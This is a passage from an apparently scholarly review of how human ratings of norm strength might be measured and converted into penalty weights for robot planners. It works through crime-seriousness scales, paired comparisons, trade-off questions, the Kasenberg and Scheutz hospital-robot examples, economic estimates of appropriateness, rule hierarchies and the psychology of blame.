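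In *The Measurement of Delinquency in Canada*, Akman, Normandeau and Turner (1967) repeated the magnitude estimation with 14 of the offences and 2,745 people, most of them students. The standard offence, in which a man steals an unlocked car and abandons it undamaged, counted as 10. Raters were to give 20 to an offence that seemed twice as serious and 5 to one that seemed half as serious, and they could not answer zero. The average scores across the 13 groups of students included 5.71 for stealing $5, 35.63 for stealing $5,000, 81.49 for rape and 188.19 for an assault that kills the victim.

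When Akman and colleagues plotted one group's scores against another's on logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line. Two groups can agree in this way and still give different ratios between the same offences. For men and women, the slope of the line was 1.09, so if women rated one offence ten times as serious as another, men would rate it about twelve times as serious.

An index built from these scores adds them up, so 33 thefts of $5 are as serious as a killing by this measure, which is hard to accept. The sociologist Robert Merton had already raised this objection in 1961, when he asked whether one homicide equals ten petty thefts, or 100, or 1,000. He thought people sense that such things can't be compared at all. Gottfredson (1981), in *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness*, treats this as a measurement problem and asks how many burglaries equal a robbery.

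Raters' own scores can't be added together in the way the index assumes. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reproduces scores from the National Survey of Crime Severity, in which a fatal stabbing scores 35 and a bomb that kills 20 people scores 70. Twenty separate fatal stabbings would total 700, ten times the bomb's score. Raters may run out of large numbers, or they may rate how wicked an act is rather than count its victims. Either way, an engineer couldn't calculate the bomb's score by adding up deaths.

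Even a rating scale with a true zero wouldn't show whether norm violations add up. Temperature in kelvins has a true zero, but combining two cups of water at 300 kelvins doesn't produce water at 600. Researchers have to test separately whether violations add up, and criminal courts don't assume that they do. Under the totality principle in English law, someone convicted of several offences gets a longer sentence than any one of them would bring, but often a shorter one than the sum of the separate sentences. A robot's planner that adds the same penalty for every minute of noise assumes that violations do add up.

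People who needed an index kept adding up weights, but some took the weights from sources other than ratings. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index uses sentencing guidelines, and the UK's statistics office, the ONS (2016), drew on it and similar measures for its Crime Severity Score. Days in prison have a zero and can be added as days. But they reflect what a legal system does, which can differ from what a community demands, and there are no sentencing guidelines for setting a hospital robot's weights.

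The order of offences by seriousness has been much more consistent than the spacing between them. Gottfredson cites several studies in which category ratings and magnitude estimates put offences in the same order. For his own survey of 162 offences, he chose a category scale from 1 to 15 and kept the answers of 1,024 students.

He also noticed, much as Malle later did, that answers bunched slightly at the ends of the scale. He rescaled the ratings by the method of successive intervals instead of adding another point to the scale. The method assumes that opinions about each offence follow a normal distribution on an underlying scale, and uses the share of answers in each category to estimate the category's width. If category 14 were narrower than category 15, the two would no longer count as equal steps. Researchers could apply the method to Malle's existing ratings without recruiting anyone.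 If no single set of category widths could reproduce the answers for all the words, the assumption would be wrong.

### Comparing violations in pairs

No published study appears to have used paired comparisons to scale norm strength for a robot, but *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations When Comparing Moral Violations* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2023) is closely related. Its roughly 4,000 British and American respondents compared short descriptions of wrongdoing, from disloyalty to cruelty. The 74 descriptions make 2,701 possible pairs, far too many for one person, so each respondent judged only six. Respondents could also answer that the two violations were about the same, and did so in 26% of comparisons in the UK and 32% in the US.

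They used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles Thurstone's but is easier to calculate by hand. Leaving out ties, it gives each violation $j$ a severity $\alpha_j$, such that

$$\log\frac{P(j \text{ worse than } k)}{P(k \text{ worse than } j)} = \alpha_j - \alpha_k$$

Suppose 73% of raters on the ward think waking a patient is worse than ignoring a question. The severities then differ by log(73/27), or about 1. If 88% think ignoring a question is worse than being late, those two severities differ by log(88/12), or about 2. If we set being late at 0, ignoring a question is at 2 and waking a patient is at 3.

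The model now predicts how raters will judge a pair we haven't used. Waking the patient and being late differ by 3, so about 95% of raters should think waking the patient is worse. If only 80% do, we can't place all three violations on one line. Perhaps raters think about manners when they compare some pairs and about health when they compare others.

This method has two advantages for norms. Raters can compare neglecting a prescription with breaking a prohibition, so both are measured in the same unit. They can also compare rudeness with injury, which reduces the risk that they use "unacceptable" differently for remarks and collisions.

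The scale still has no meaningful zero. Setting lateness at 10 instead of 0 would move the others to 12 and 13 and change none of the predictions. The severities can also be written as $e^{\alpha}$, which gives about 1, 7.4 and 20. The 20 means that the odds are 20 to 1 that a rater will call waking the patient worse than being late. It doesn't mean that waking the patient is 20 times as bad, so these numbers aren't a ratio scale of severity.

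A more basic problem is that the method may treat an obvious difference as a large one. Nearly everybody would agree that two minutes of noise beside a sleeping patient is worse than one, so the model would place the two very far apart, though the extra minute may hardly matter. When everybody agrees, the logarithm is infinite and the model can't give a finite distance.

Trynes (1993) had 78 students and army personnel in New Zealand compare ten crimes, ranging from murder to cannabis use. They agreed almost unanimously on so many pairs that Trynes had to use a version of Thurstone's method for incomplete data. Robot designers would face the same problem with norms about injury, and could add violations of intermediate severity so that people still disagree about how to order neighbouring items. Response times might also help. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude*,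 people compared all pairs of 20 violations and took longer to decide when two violations were closer in severity (a distance effect). Response times could therefore differ even between pairs with equally unanimous answers.

All these models assume there is a consistent order to find, which seems fairly safe for individuals. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested whether people who think A is worse than B and B is worse than C also think A is worse than C. Each of the 28 participants made choices that fitted a single consistent order, with some noise. But a model with tighter limits on the errors did poorly, which matters for methods that turn errors into distances, because they need a good account of the errors.

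Best-worst choices are a quicker way to collect similar data. A rater sees four violations and picks the worst and the least bad. These two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. The method assumes that people use the same scale for both choices. An analyst can check this by estimating severities separately from the "worst" and "least bad" answers. If the spacing differs between the two sets of estimates, people used different scales.

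### Asking how many times stronger

Magnitude estimation could in principle measure the ratios between norms' strengths, which paired comparisons can't. A researcher might set the norm against waking a patient at 10 and ask people to rate other norms in proportion. This assumes that people can judge ratios of strength, which researchers can test.

Suppose four norms have true strengths of 1, 3, 6 and 10. The first two have the larger ratio (3 compared with about 1.7), and the last two have the larger difference (4 compared with 2). If people can judge both ratios and differences, they should rank the first pair higher when we ask "how many times stronger?" and the last pair higher when we ask "how much stronger?"

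People don't seem to divide when someone asks them for a ratio. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) gave people six comparison tasks and found that a theory in which people subtract could explain the order of the answers in all six with a single set of values. A theory in which people divide when asked for a ratio could not. *Problems with So-Called “Direct” Scaling* (1982) also concludes from this line of research that people work out a difference whether they are asked for a difference or a ratio. When they have to report a "ratio", their answers grow roughly exponentially with that difference. Checking that the reported ratios multiply together consistently wouldn't reveal this, because exponentials of differences do so too.

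If that is right, a killing that scores 188 is several steps more serious than a petty theft that scores about 6, but nobody has shown that it is 33 times as serious. Ordinary category ratings would also look somewhat better than their reputation, because the 1982 paper reports that they grow roughly in line with differences. Malle's ratings might then be close to an interval scale, at least below the top of the scale, where many of them cluster.

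Magnitude estimation also gives everyone the same benchmark for comparison, a benefit that doesn't depend on ratios. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* reports nine experiments in which people using ordinary rating scales rated a humiliating prank as at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder. This absurd result disappeared when people used magnitude estimation with an explicit moral benchmark. Designers who want to cover both manners and injuries in one questionnaire have good reason to use the same method.

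Researchers should choose the benchmark carefully. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, who readily condemned a worse act more strongly when they started from a milder one, but often condemned the milder act just as much when they started from the worse one. If the benchmark is running over a patient's foot, raters may give a rude remark too high a number. Researchers could give half the raters a mild benchmark and the other half a severe one. If the two groups give different ratios for the same two norms, at least one set is wrong.

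### Asking for trade-offs

A planner has to trade violations against risks and against each other, so one could simply ask people to make the trades. For example, raters could say how likely a patient's fall would have to be before it was worth waking the patient to prevent it. If the answer is 1 in 20, and having no violation costs nothing, then

$$w_{\text{wake}} = \frac{1}{20} \times w_{\text{fall}}$$

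and letting the patient fall counts 20 times as much as waking them. The question has a built-in zero, because one of the possible outcomes is that nothing bad happens.

This interpretation is valid only if people treat probabilities the way the formula does, which can be checked with a third norm. Suppose raters think that certainly waking the patient is as bad as a 1 in 20 chance of a fall, and that certainly being late is as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of waking the patient. They should then think that certainly being late is as bad as a 1 in 200 chance of a fall. If they say 1 in 50 when asked directly, the three answers can't all be right.

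Large ratios are hard to measure this way, because few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000. Raters could instead make three trades of 1 in 20, using two norms of intermediate strength, to cover the factor of 8,000 between Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights for injury and interruption. But if every answer were too high by a factor of two, the final ratio would be wrong by a factor of eight.

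Trade-offs can also test whether violations add up. Raters who judge a 1 in 10 chance of waking a patient to be as bad as one late delivery should judge ten late deliveries to be as bad as one certain waking. If they say it takes 40 late deliveries, or change their answer when all ten go to the same patient, the planner shouldn't add a fixed penalty for each late delivery.

Some people will refuse to name any number. They may think that no amount of punctuality could justify even a small risk of a patient falling. A researcher who discards these answers as incomplete could be discarding sincere ones. A sincere refusal means that the person wants one norm to take priority over the other whatever the totals are, which a finite weight can't express.

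## Converting ratings into norm weights

A suitable function for converting ratings into weights depends on how the planner uses the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner multiplies them by durations and probabilities, then adds the products.

### How the planner charges for violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz represent a norm as a pair $\langle w, \phi \rangle$, where $w$ is a positive weight and $\phi$ is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false statements. The duty to clean becomes "always, the rooms are clean", and the norm against interrupting becomes "always, the robot does not talk until the human is not talking". The weights are 1 for cleaning, 5 for not interrupting, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for preventing injury.

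The planner turns each formula into an automaton that reads the time steps in order and tracks whether the robot is complying. When the robot suspends a norm, that norm's automaton skips the step and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) equivalently defines the violation cost, before weighting, as the smallest number of steps that must be cut from the robot's whole history for the rest to satisfy the norm, with later steps counting for less.

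With a discount factor $d$ of 0.99, each step counts 1% less than the one before it. The total over all norms is

$$\text{Violation cost} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} d^{\,t} \sum_i w_i\, s_{i,t}$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if the robot suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 if it keeps it. Discounting gives even a permanent violation a finite cost, $w/(1-0.99)$, or 100 times the weight. Because the human moves at random, the planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected cost.

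In one simulated scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will dry up in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for the dirty floor, and the penalty for vacuuming the puddle is 200 for the damage. The robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if the human makes a mess there.

Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the planner's computing time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms. Each added norm doubles the number of ways to keep or suspend the norms, so ten norms produce 1,024 combinations for every physical action. They also call it debatable whether a future violation should count for less than a present one.

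### Broken glass

In another scenario, broken glass on the floor injures the human whenever they walk in and damages the robot if the robot vacuums it. At first the robot has no way to warn anyone. The human has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step, so the penalty for ignoring the glass for one step is at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming it is 200, so the robot damages itself to protect the human.

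Kasenberg and Scheutz then let the robot give a warning, which makes the glass harmless to the human. The robot needs one step to reach the human, who will still be on the phone with a probability of 0.8. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass where it is and violates its cleaning duty forever. The expected cost is

$$5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 103.96$$

This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and stays away from the glass.

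The interruption contributes only 3.96 to the total, and the dirty floor contributes the other 100. That makes the discount factor as important as the weights. With a factor of 0.995, the floor alone would contribute 200 and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Few people could say whether 0.99 or 0.995 is right, and the engineer couldn't find out from a questionnaire about norm strength.

### Strength as a common currency

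A robot also has to weigh norms against its ordinary goals, such as finishing quickly. One option is to express everything in the units of the goal, for example by treating politeness as worth a certain amount of saved energy. Malle and colleagues object that a saved kilowatt-hour has a known and stable value, while the value of following a norm is often symbolic and may change unexpectedly. Their 2020 proposal instead treats the goals as norms, with "be efficient" at a force of 0.3, and penalizes the robot only for violations.

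The proposal doesn't include a formula for turning force into a penalty. The simplest reading is that the force is the weight. Suppose the penalty for being slow is 0.3 at every step. Four steps of delay add up to a penalty of about 1.2, while violating the strongest possible norm for one step adds a penalty of 1. The robot would therefore knock someone over to avoid arriving four steps late. An engineer could penalize lateness only once, but then a robot that was already late would have no reason to hurry.

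Community members could correct some of these mistakes in the training game that Malle and colleagues describe. But a teacher may only say which of two norms is stronger, and the proposal doesn't specify how much the robot should then change the force of each. Malle and colleagues wrote that a full test was still to come.

Malle returned to the problem with other colleagues in *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023), which argues for behaviour trees and discusses challenges they leave unsolved. A behaviour tree is a branching list of checks and actions that a robot runs through repeatedly in a fixed order. A designer could place the check "is someone in danger?" ahead of "is someone speaking?", and the robot would give its warning without comparing any numbers. But the designer has to foresee the conflict to put the branches in the right order.

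### Ratings in place of the chosen weights

Nobody appears to have run Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner with human ratings. But the glass scenario needs little arithmetic, so we can work out what the planner would do with the average ratings of Malle's deontic words as weights.

Nobody has rated these four norms either, so we have to choose a word for each. The choices most favourable to warning are the weakest prescription for cleaning ("suggested", 5.36), the weakest prohibition for interrupting ("frowned upon", 4.25) and the strongest prohibition for damage ("forbidden", 10.58). Warning then costs

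$$4.25 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 + \frac{5.36}{1-0.99} \approx 539$$

and vacuuming costs 10.58. The choice reverses, and it isn't close. The robot would wreck itself over a floor that someone merely suggested it clean. The human's safety has nothing to do with it, because the warning would have protected them just as well.

The ratings put damage above cleaning, but "forbidden" scores only about twice as high as "suggested". Two steps of dirty floor therefore outweigh the damage, and the floor would stay dirty forever if the robot heeded the warning. For the robot to heed it, damage needs more than 100 times the weight of cleaning.

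An exponential conversion spreads the weights out much further. If $r$ is the rating, the weight is

$$w = b^{\,r}$$

and each extra point of strength multiplies the weight by $b$. Adding 5 to every rating, which can reverse the choice of a robot that sums the ratings directly, now multiplies every weight by $b^5$, so the cheapest plan stays the cheapest. The ratings therefore only have to form an interval scale. (They also have to measure prescriptions and prohibitions in the same unit, which nobody has established for Malle's words.)

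| Conversion | Cost of warning | Cost of vacuuming | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights | 103.96 | 200 | Warns |
| Rating as weight | 539 | 10.58 | Vacuums |
| Rating squared | 2,887 | 112 | Vacuums |
| 2 to the power of the rating | 4,122 | 1,531 | Vacuums |
| 3 to the power of the rating | 36,172 | 111,672 | Warns |

If cleaning is only "suggested", the robot switches to warning when $b$ exceeds about 2.4. If the community says a cleaning robot is "expected" to clean (8.87), which seems more realistic, $b$ has to exceed about 15. If cleaning is "required" (10.30), $b$ has to exceed about 14 million.

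The ratings don't determine $b$, so the engineer has to get it from another source. A rater who gives one norm a 7 and another an 8 has said that the second is stronger, and perhaps by how much on the rating scale, but not how many minutes of violating the first would be as bad as one minute of violating the second.

A large $b$ also magnifies errors in the ratings. The confidence interval for "suggested" extends 0.43 points either side of its mean, so with $b = 15$, the weight at the upper end of the interval is 3.2 times the weight at the mean.

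The weight also depends on whether we average the ratings before or after converting them. In the blood pressure example, 55 people rated the norm against waking a patient at 3 and 45 rated it at 10. With $b = 2.4$, converting the mean of 6.15, which is roughly midway between the two ratings, gives a weight of about 218. Converting each person's rating first and then averaging gives about 2,861, which is equivalent to a rating of 9.1 and so close to what the 45 people chose.

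A single value of $b$ may not be enough. If interrupting is "frowned upon" and injury is "forbidden", Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights imply a $b$ of about 4. But their weights for injury and for damage to the robot differ by a factor of 200, and if both are "forbidden", every value of $b$ gives the two norms equal weights. An engineer who thinks injury should never be traded off against other norms would have to take it out of the sum and make it an absolute constraint.

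### Inferring weights from behaviour

An engineer could infer the weights from people's behaviour instead of converting ratings. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method for this, inverse norm conflict resolution, takes a list of norms and a record of someone's behaviour. It works out how the planner would behave with some set of weights, measures how far this is from the observed behaviour, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It measures the difference as relative entropy, which is zero when the two patterns of behaviour match exactly.

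How much this reveals depends on the conflicts people happen to face. Suppose we see someone warn the human about the glass and leave it on the floor. If that person plans as the robot does, then

$$w_{\text{damage}} > 100\, w_{\text{clean}} + 0.792\, w_{\text{interrupt}}$$

This sets a lower limit on the weight of damage but no upper limit. With the original weights for the other two norms, damage could weigh 105 or a million. To find an upper limit, we would have to watch someone accept the damage to avoid violating a different norm, but people rarely have to choose between serious harms.

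Behaviour reflects what is common as well as what people demand. If nurses on a busy ward constantly interrupt each other, the algorithm will give a low weight to the norm against interrupting, however much the nurses resent being interrupted. The method would suit a robot that should act as people do, but a norm weight is supposed to represent what people demand.

Ratings and behaviour might work better together, though nobody seems to have tried combining them. The ratings would give each norm a position on the scale, and a few observed choices would determine $b$. If people on the ward agree that the robot should warn about the glass, $b$ must be above 2.4 (or 15, depending on the word for cleaning), and a choice in some other conflict could show that it is below 50. This would take far fewer observations than estimating every weight separately. It would also expose a bad conversion function,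 because no value of $b$ would fit all the choices.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) say that the weighted planner and the methods for inferring weights were feasible only in small domains. Their newer method has no weights. A simulated shopper watches what others in a supermarket do in each situation. If they all do the same thing, it treats that action as obligatory, and if they do different things, it treats each of them as permitted. It treats anything it hasn't seen as forbidden. The shopper then learns its task within these limits, and it violated no norms in the simulation.

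Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action everyone takes may be the best one without being a duty. The lack of weights is a bigger limitation when norms conflict. A robot that has watched nurses interrupt conversations in emergencies would learn to do so in the same situations, but it would have no weights for resolving a conflict it hadn't seen.

*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for inferring priorities that change with the context. The method learns a separate reward function for each norm, plus a function that divides a total priority of 1 among the norms according to the situation. In one simulation, a waiter crosses a 15-by-15 grid to reach the kitchen. It has to serve guests who want something and keep away from those who don't, and the guests keep changing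 their minds.

This keeps the computation manageable, because the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of norms. But this approach assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the context. A waiter doesn't make guests thirsty by walking past them, but a hospital robot that enters a room noisily can change the context from "patient asleep" to "patient awake", which changes the norms that apply.

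### Teaching by instruction and feedback

People could also correct a robot while it acts. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, simulated a robot on a grid of 50 cells in five colours. The robot had to reach a cell of the goal colour and avoid cells of prohibited colours, which stood for rooms it wasn't allowed to enter. It didn't know what the colours meant and had to learn a reward value for each.

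At each step, the teacher either named the correct action or scored the action the robot had just taken. When the teacher named an action, the robot changed its reward values to make that action more likely. When the teacher scored an action, the robot made that action more or less likely, and a bigger score led to a bigger change.

The teachers were all computer programs. A mixture of 70% instructions and 30% scores seemed the best compromise between reaching the goal and staying out of prohibited rooms, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference. A mixture is also realistic, since most people who trained an agent to act appropriately in a medical setting in earlier experiments used both.

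How far ahead the teacher looked made a larger difference. Some of the teacher programs scored the long-term results of the robot's current behaviour, but the robot treated each score as a rating of its latest action. As a result, a far-sighted robot reached the goal but broke many norms, while a short-sighted robot broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Programs that compared only the latest action with the ideal one taught far-sighted robots to reach the goal with few violations. A human teacher who gives a −2 might be rating either the latest action or the long-term results of the robot's behaviour.

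The scores therefore aren't strength ratings, even when they look like them. The experiment also tested only one kind of norm, against entering certain rooms, so it can't show whether feedback would produce the right ratio between the weights of two norms. Hsiung and colleagues plan to test human teachers and note that the robot will then have to cope with teachers who disagree.

### What a point of appropriateness is worth in dollars

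Economists have measured how much a rated norm counts in real choices. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, start from the assumption that people care about money and about acting appropriately:

$$u(a) = \beta\,\pi(a) + \gamma N(a)$$

Here $u(a)$ is how attractive an action $a$ is, $\pi(a)$ is the money it brings and $N(a)$ is its average appropriateness rating. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights people put on money and on appropriateness.

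Krupka and Weber collected the ratings from 199 people and paid them for matching the most common answer. Raters chose among four answers, which the researchers scored as −1 (very inappropriate), −1/3, 1/3 and 1 (very appropriate). The researchers spaced the scores evenly because this was simple and intuitive.

The ratings covered two versions of a game in which one player divides $10. In the standard version, the divider starts with all the money and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both players start with $5 and the divider can also take the other player's money. The possible outcomes are the same, but the raters judged taking more harshly than failing to give. A divider who ended up with $8 received an average rating of −0.44 in the standard version and −0.67 in the bully version.

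Another 106 people then divided real money. To fit their choices, Krupka and Weber estimated $\beta$ at 0.656 and $\gamma$ at 1.858. The difference between a very appropriate and a very inappropriate action is 2 points, so it is worth

$$\frac{2\gamma}{\beta} = \frac{2 \times 1.858}{0.656} \approx \$5.66$$

The formula, unlike the money alone, explains why more people chose an equal split in the bully game than in the standard game. In the standard game, keeping everything has a utility of 6.56 − 1.49 = 5.07 and an equal split has 3.28 + 1.62 = 4.90, so keeping everything is slightly more attractive. In the bully game, the utilities are 4.89 and 5.01, so the equal split is more attractive. In the experiment, 16 people kept everything in each game, but the number who chose an equal split rose from 8 in the standard game to 18 in the bully game.

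Krupka and Weber also applied their method to earlier experiments by other researchers. One gave nearly the same price, $5.68, another gave $2.67, and all the data together gave $4.95. These estimates are fairly stable for such different experiments, but a robot whose weights might be off by a factor of two would still get some close conflicts wrong.

This is the most direct evidence on how to convert ratings into weights, and a robot's designers could copy the method. They might replace the money with minutes of a nurse's time. They might also ask people on the ward what the robot should do rather than what they would do themselves, because a student who keeps $10 meant for sharing may still want a robot to be fair.

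The prices can't be extended to more serious norms, though. Keeping all the money averaged −0.80 in the standard game, and the scale stops at −1. If the same people had rated injuring the other player, their average could have been only 0.20 points lower, so the formula would make injury at most 57 cents worse than keeping all the money. Krupka and Weber used the formula only for dividing small sums, where this problem doesn't arise. A designer who wants one formula for both manners and injuries would need a scale that extends lower or a nonlinear conversion.

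### Using only the order

Some planners for self-driving cars avoid converting ratings into weights by using only the rules' order of importance. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two routes by the most important rule each one breaks, and prefers the route for which that rule ranks lower. In its example, leaving the lane is better than driving too close to a parked vehicle. Rules can also rank equally, as lane keeping and the speed limit do.

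Malle's ten words would fit this format well, since raters agree on their average order and norms with the same word, such as "required", can share a level. Before they built their planner, Kasenberg and Scheutz similarly suggested ranking the norms first and using weights only among norms of equal rank. Weights would then have to cover much smaller differences than the one between bad manners and injury.

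An engineer can also turn a ranking of norms into weights by making the gaps between the weights large enough. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives each rule a reward larger than the rewards for all less important rules combined. Powers of any number above 2 meet this condition, and one of the paper's examples uses 2.01. A base of 2.01 is enough when each rule counts once per journey. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, a permanent violation counts 100 times, so the base would have to be about 101 for one immediate violation to outweigh permanent violations of every weaker norm.

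With their four norms in the order cleaning, interrupting, damage and injury, the weights would be 1, 101, 10,201 and 1,030,301. The penalty would be about 180 for warning the human about the glass and 10,201 for vacuuming it, so the robot would warn the human.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents an algorithm for computing how large the weights need to be in a particular environment. The designer lists the norms in order of priority, and the algorithm treats avoiding violations of each norm as a separate objective. It finds every behaviour that would be best under some set of weights. From these it picks the one with the fewest violations of the top norm, using the second norm to break ties, and so on. It then calculates the smallest weights that make this behaviour score higher than all the others.

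They tested it on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid dangerous areas, but the only way to the market led through one. With only the norm about danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms ranked in that order, it crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and stayed out of another, even though that one would have led to more resources.

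The higher-priority norm, about sunset, got a weight of 15.5, and the lower-priority norm, against danger, got 57.5. This is presumably because the merchant also earned rewards for gathering and selling goods. Those rewards already led it to the market, so the sunset norm needed little extra weight, but they also encouraged it to cross the second dangerous area to reach the resources beyond, so the danger norm needed a larger penalty. In another test, with a different second norm and a merchant that had to keep moving towards the market, the danger norm needed a weight of only 2.9.

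So the smallest weight that works depends partly on what the robot would gain by breaking the norm and on which other norms apply. No conversion function could reproduce these weights from ratings, because raters don't know what the robot would gain by breaking a norm. A designer could still choose weights that follow the norms' order of priority. Raising the sunset norm's weight from 15.5 to 100, for example, wouldn't change the merchant's behaviour, since the merchant already put that norm first.

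The computation for the two conflicting norms took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, requirements that Neufeld and colleagues call steep. Suspending a norm later takes less computation because the algorithm can reuse most of the earlier work, so a robot that had to be quiet only at night wouldn't need to start the computation again every morning.

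*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* adds a safeguard against a robot that evades a norm by creating an exception to it. For instance, a robot that may not talk beside a sleeping patient might wake the patient so that the norm no longer applies. One of the paper's agents, which ranks its objectives lexicographically, counts this as a violation if it was responsible for the exception. It makes an allowance if it was following a course of action on which it expected to comply with the norm.

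Strict orderings of norms have problems too. If the norm against injury always comes first, a robot that could reduce someone's risk of injury by one in a million would have to do so before anything else. It might guard the broken glass forever. Finite weights avoid this because a small enough risk of injury counts for less than a dirty floor.

Ordering norms also exaggerates small differences between their ratings. If one norm averages 6.3 and another 5.4, the first gets absolute priority, even though many raters would rank them the other way. It would be safer to put norms on different levels only when raters clearly separate them, and to use weights or ask a person when norms on the same level conflict. If a robot is uncertain about a norm's strength, it could check whether its decision would change anywhere within the plausible range of strengths, and ask for help only if it would.

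### Robots with human ratings

No published robot appears to choose its actions using human ratings of norm strength as weights. For the robots and agents described here, designers chose the weights, an algorithm derived them from an ordering, or the agent learned them from behaviour or simulated teachers. Krupka and Weber combined human ratings with estimated weights, but they did so to predict people's choices.

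Such ratings could also be used in a different task, deciding how a robot should respond when a person violates a norm, which *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) addresses. Its formula for the moral benefit of responding sums how much the robot would correct each observer's estimate of the violation's severity. The paper suggests the true severity could be learned from human data. Because the formula uses only differences between severities, ratings on an interval scale would be enough.

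Newer agents may still need norm weights, even though many can work out from a description what people would consider appropriate. *NormAct* (2026) tested whether agents in simulated surroundings follow norms that nobody has mentioned, such as putting back a shared object. In 779 of 1,650 trials, they completed the task but broke the norm. A specific cue about the norm raised compliance to 63.8%, but the agents both complied and finished the task in only 50.6% of trials. As the cues became more explicit, the agents overlooked the norm less often, but more of their errors came from balancing it badly against the task. Telling an agent about a norm evidently doesn't specify how much of the task it should give up to comply, and a norm weight would.

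## Testing whether rated strength predicts blame

A robot's norm weights can be consistent with each other and still not match what people on the ward care about. One way to check is to compare the weights with how people react to violations. Malle writes that his scale of deontic words "should be a strong predictor of moral judgments", because someone who knows how strong a norm is should also know how bad or wrong it is to violate it. He did not test this, as the participants in his four studies judged only words.

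He also explains that the test is difficult because the effect of the norm itself is hard to isolate. People judging a violation also consider the harm it did, the offender's state of mind and even the offender's character.

### Why blame is the natural test

Malle's prediction concerns how bad or wrong a violation is, but a robot's designers have more reason to measure blame. The weights are supposed to make the robot break whichever norm people mind it breaking least. If the weights are right, people should blame the robot least for the option with the lowest violation cost. Researchers can also use blame to check the ratings, since people may agree about the strength of "forbidden" only because they know what the word means. If a community says it demands something but blames nobody for ignoring it, the demand probably isn't very strong.

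The difficulty with this test is that people rate the strength of norms but blame agents. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish between declaring a norm, judging an event by that norm ("that was bad") and judging an agent for causing the event. Two people who violate the same norm can deserve very different amounts of blame.

### From a violation to blame

According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, people arrive at blame by answering a series of questions, usually in this order:

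1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Good reasons leave little blame and bad reasons leave a lot.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so? People blame an agent for an accident only if they answer yes to both.

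Norm strength presumably matters most at the start of a blame judgment. In a later review, *Moral Judgments* (2021), Malle suggests that the norm's seriousness helps set an initial level of blame. The answers to the later questions would then raise or lower it.

Some evidence supports the order of the questions. Malle and colleagues describe experiments in which people read about a bad event and could ask for more information. They mostly asked about the cause first, then about intention, and then, if the act was intentional, about reasons. The order was similar when the researchers offered the information and gave people only two seconds to accept or refuse it. In another experiment, people read that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most readers take to be an accident. They revised their blame more slowly after learning Eric's reasons than after learning whether he could have prevented it,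 as one would expect if they had to reconsider whether he acted intentionally. These experiments don't show how much each answer raises or lowers blame.

Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018) propose in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* that people blame automatically and then reinterpret the evidence to fit. Someone annoyed by a noisy robot might decide that it could easily have been quieter. Malle argues in his review that the evidence for this kind of theory is mostly indirect. But if the theory is even partly right, some of the blame in an experiment will reflect how people feel about robots rather than which norm the robot broke.

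### A weak norm broken on purpose

Suppose a patient complains about a hospital porter, and the porter takes revenge by talking loudly beside the patient's bed at night. A second porter is pushing an empty bed down a corridor when a visitor steps backwards out of a doorway, and the bed knocks the visitor over. The table is based on the assumption that people would call the loud talking "frowned upon" and knocking someone over "forbidden".

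| | Talking beside the bed | Knocking over the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the norm | 4.25 | 10.58 |
| Did the porter cause it? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it intentional? | Yes | No |
| What was the reason? | Revenge | – |
| Should the porter have prevented it? | – | Yes |
| Could the porter have prevented it? | – | No |
| Blame | Substantial | Little or none |

The theory has no formula for the amount of blame, so we have to invent one. Suppose blame equals the norm's full strength for a spiteful violation and a tenth of that strength for an accident that nobody could have prevented. The noisy porter then gets 4.25 points of blame and the porter with the bed gets 1.06. If the porter with the bed had been looking at a phone, blame might be 60% of the norm's strength, or 6.35 points.

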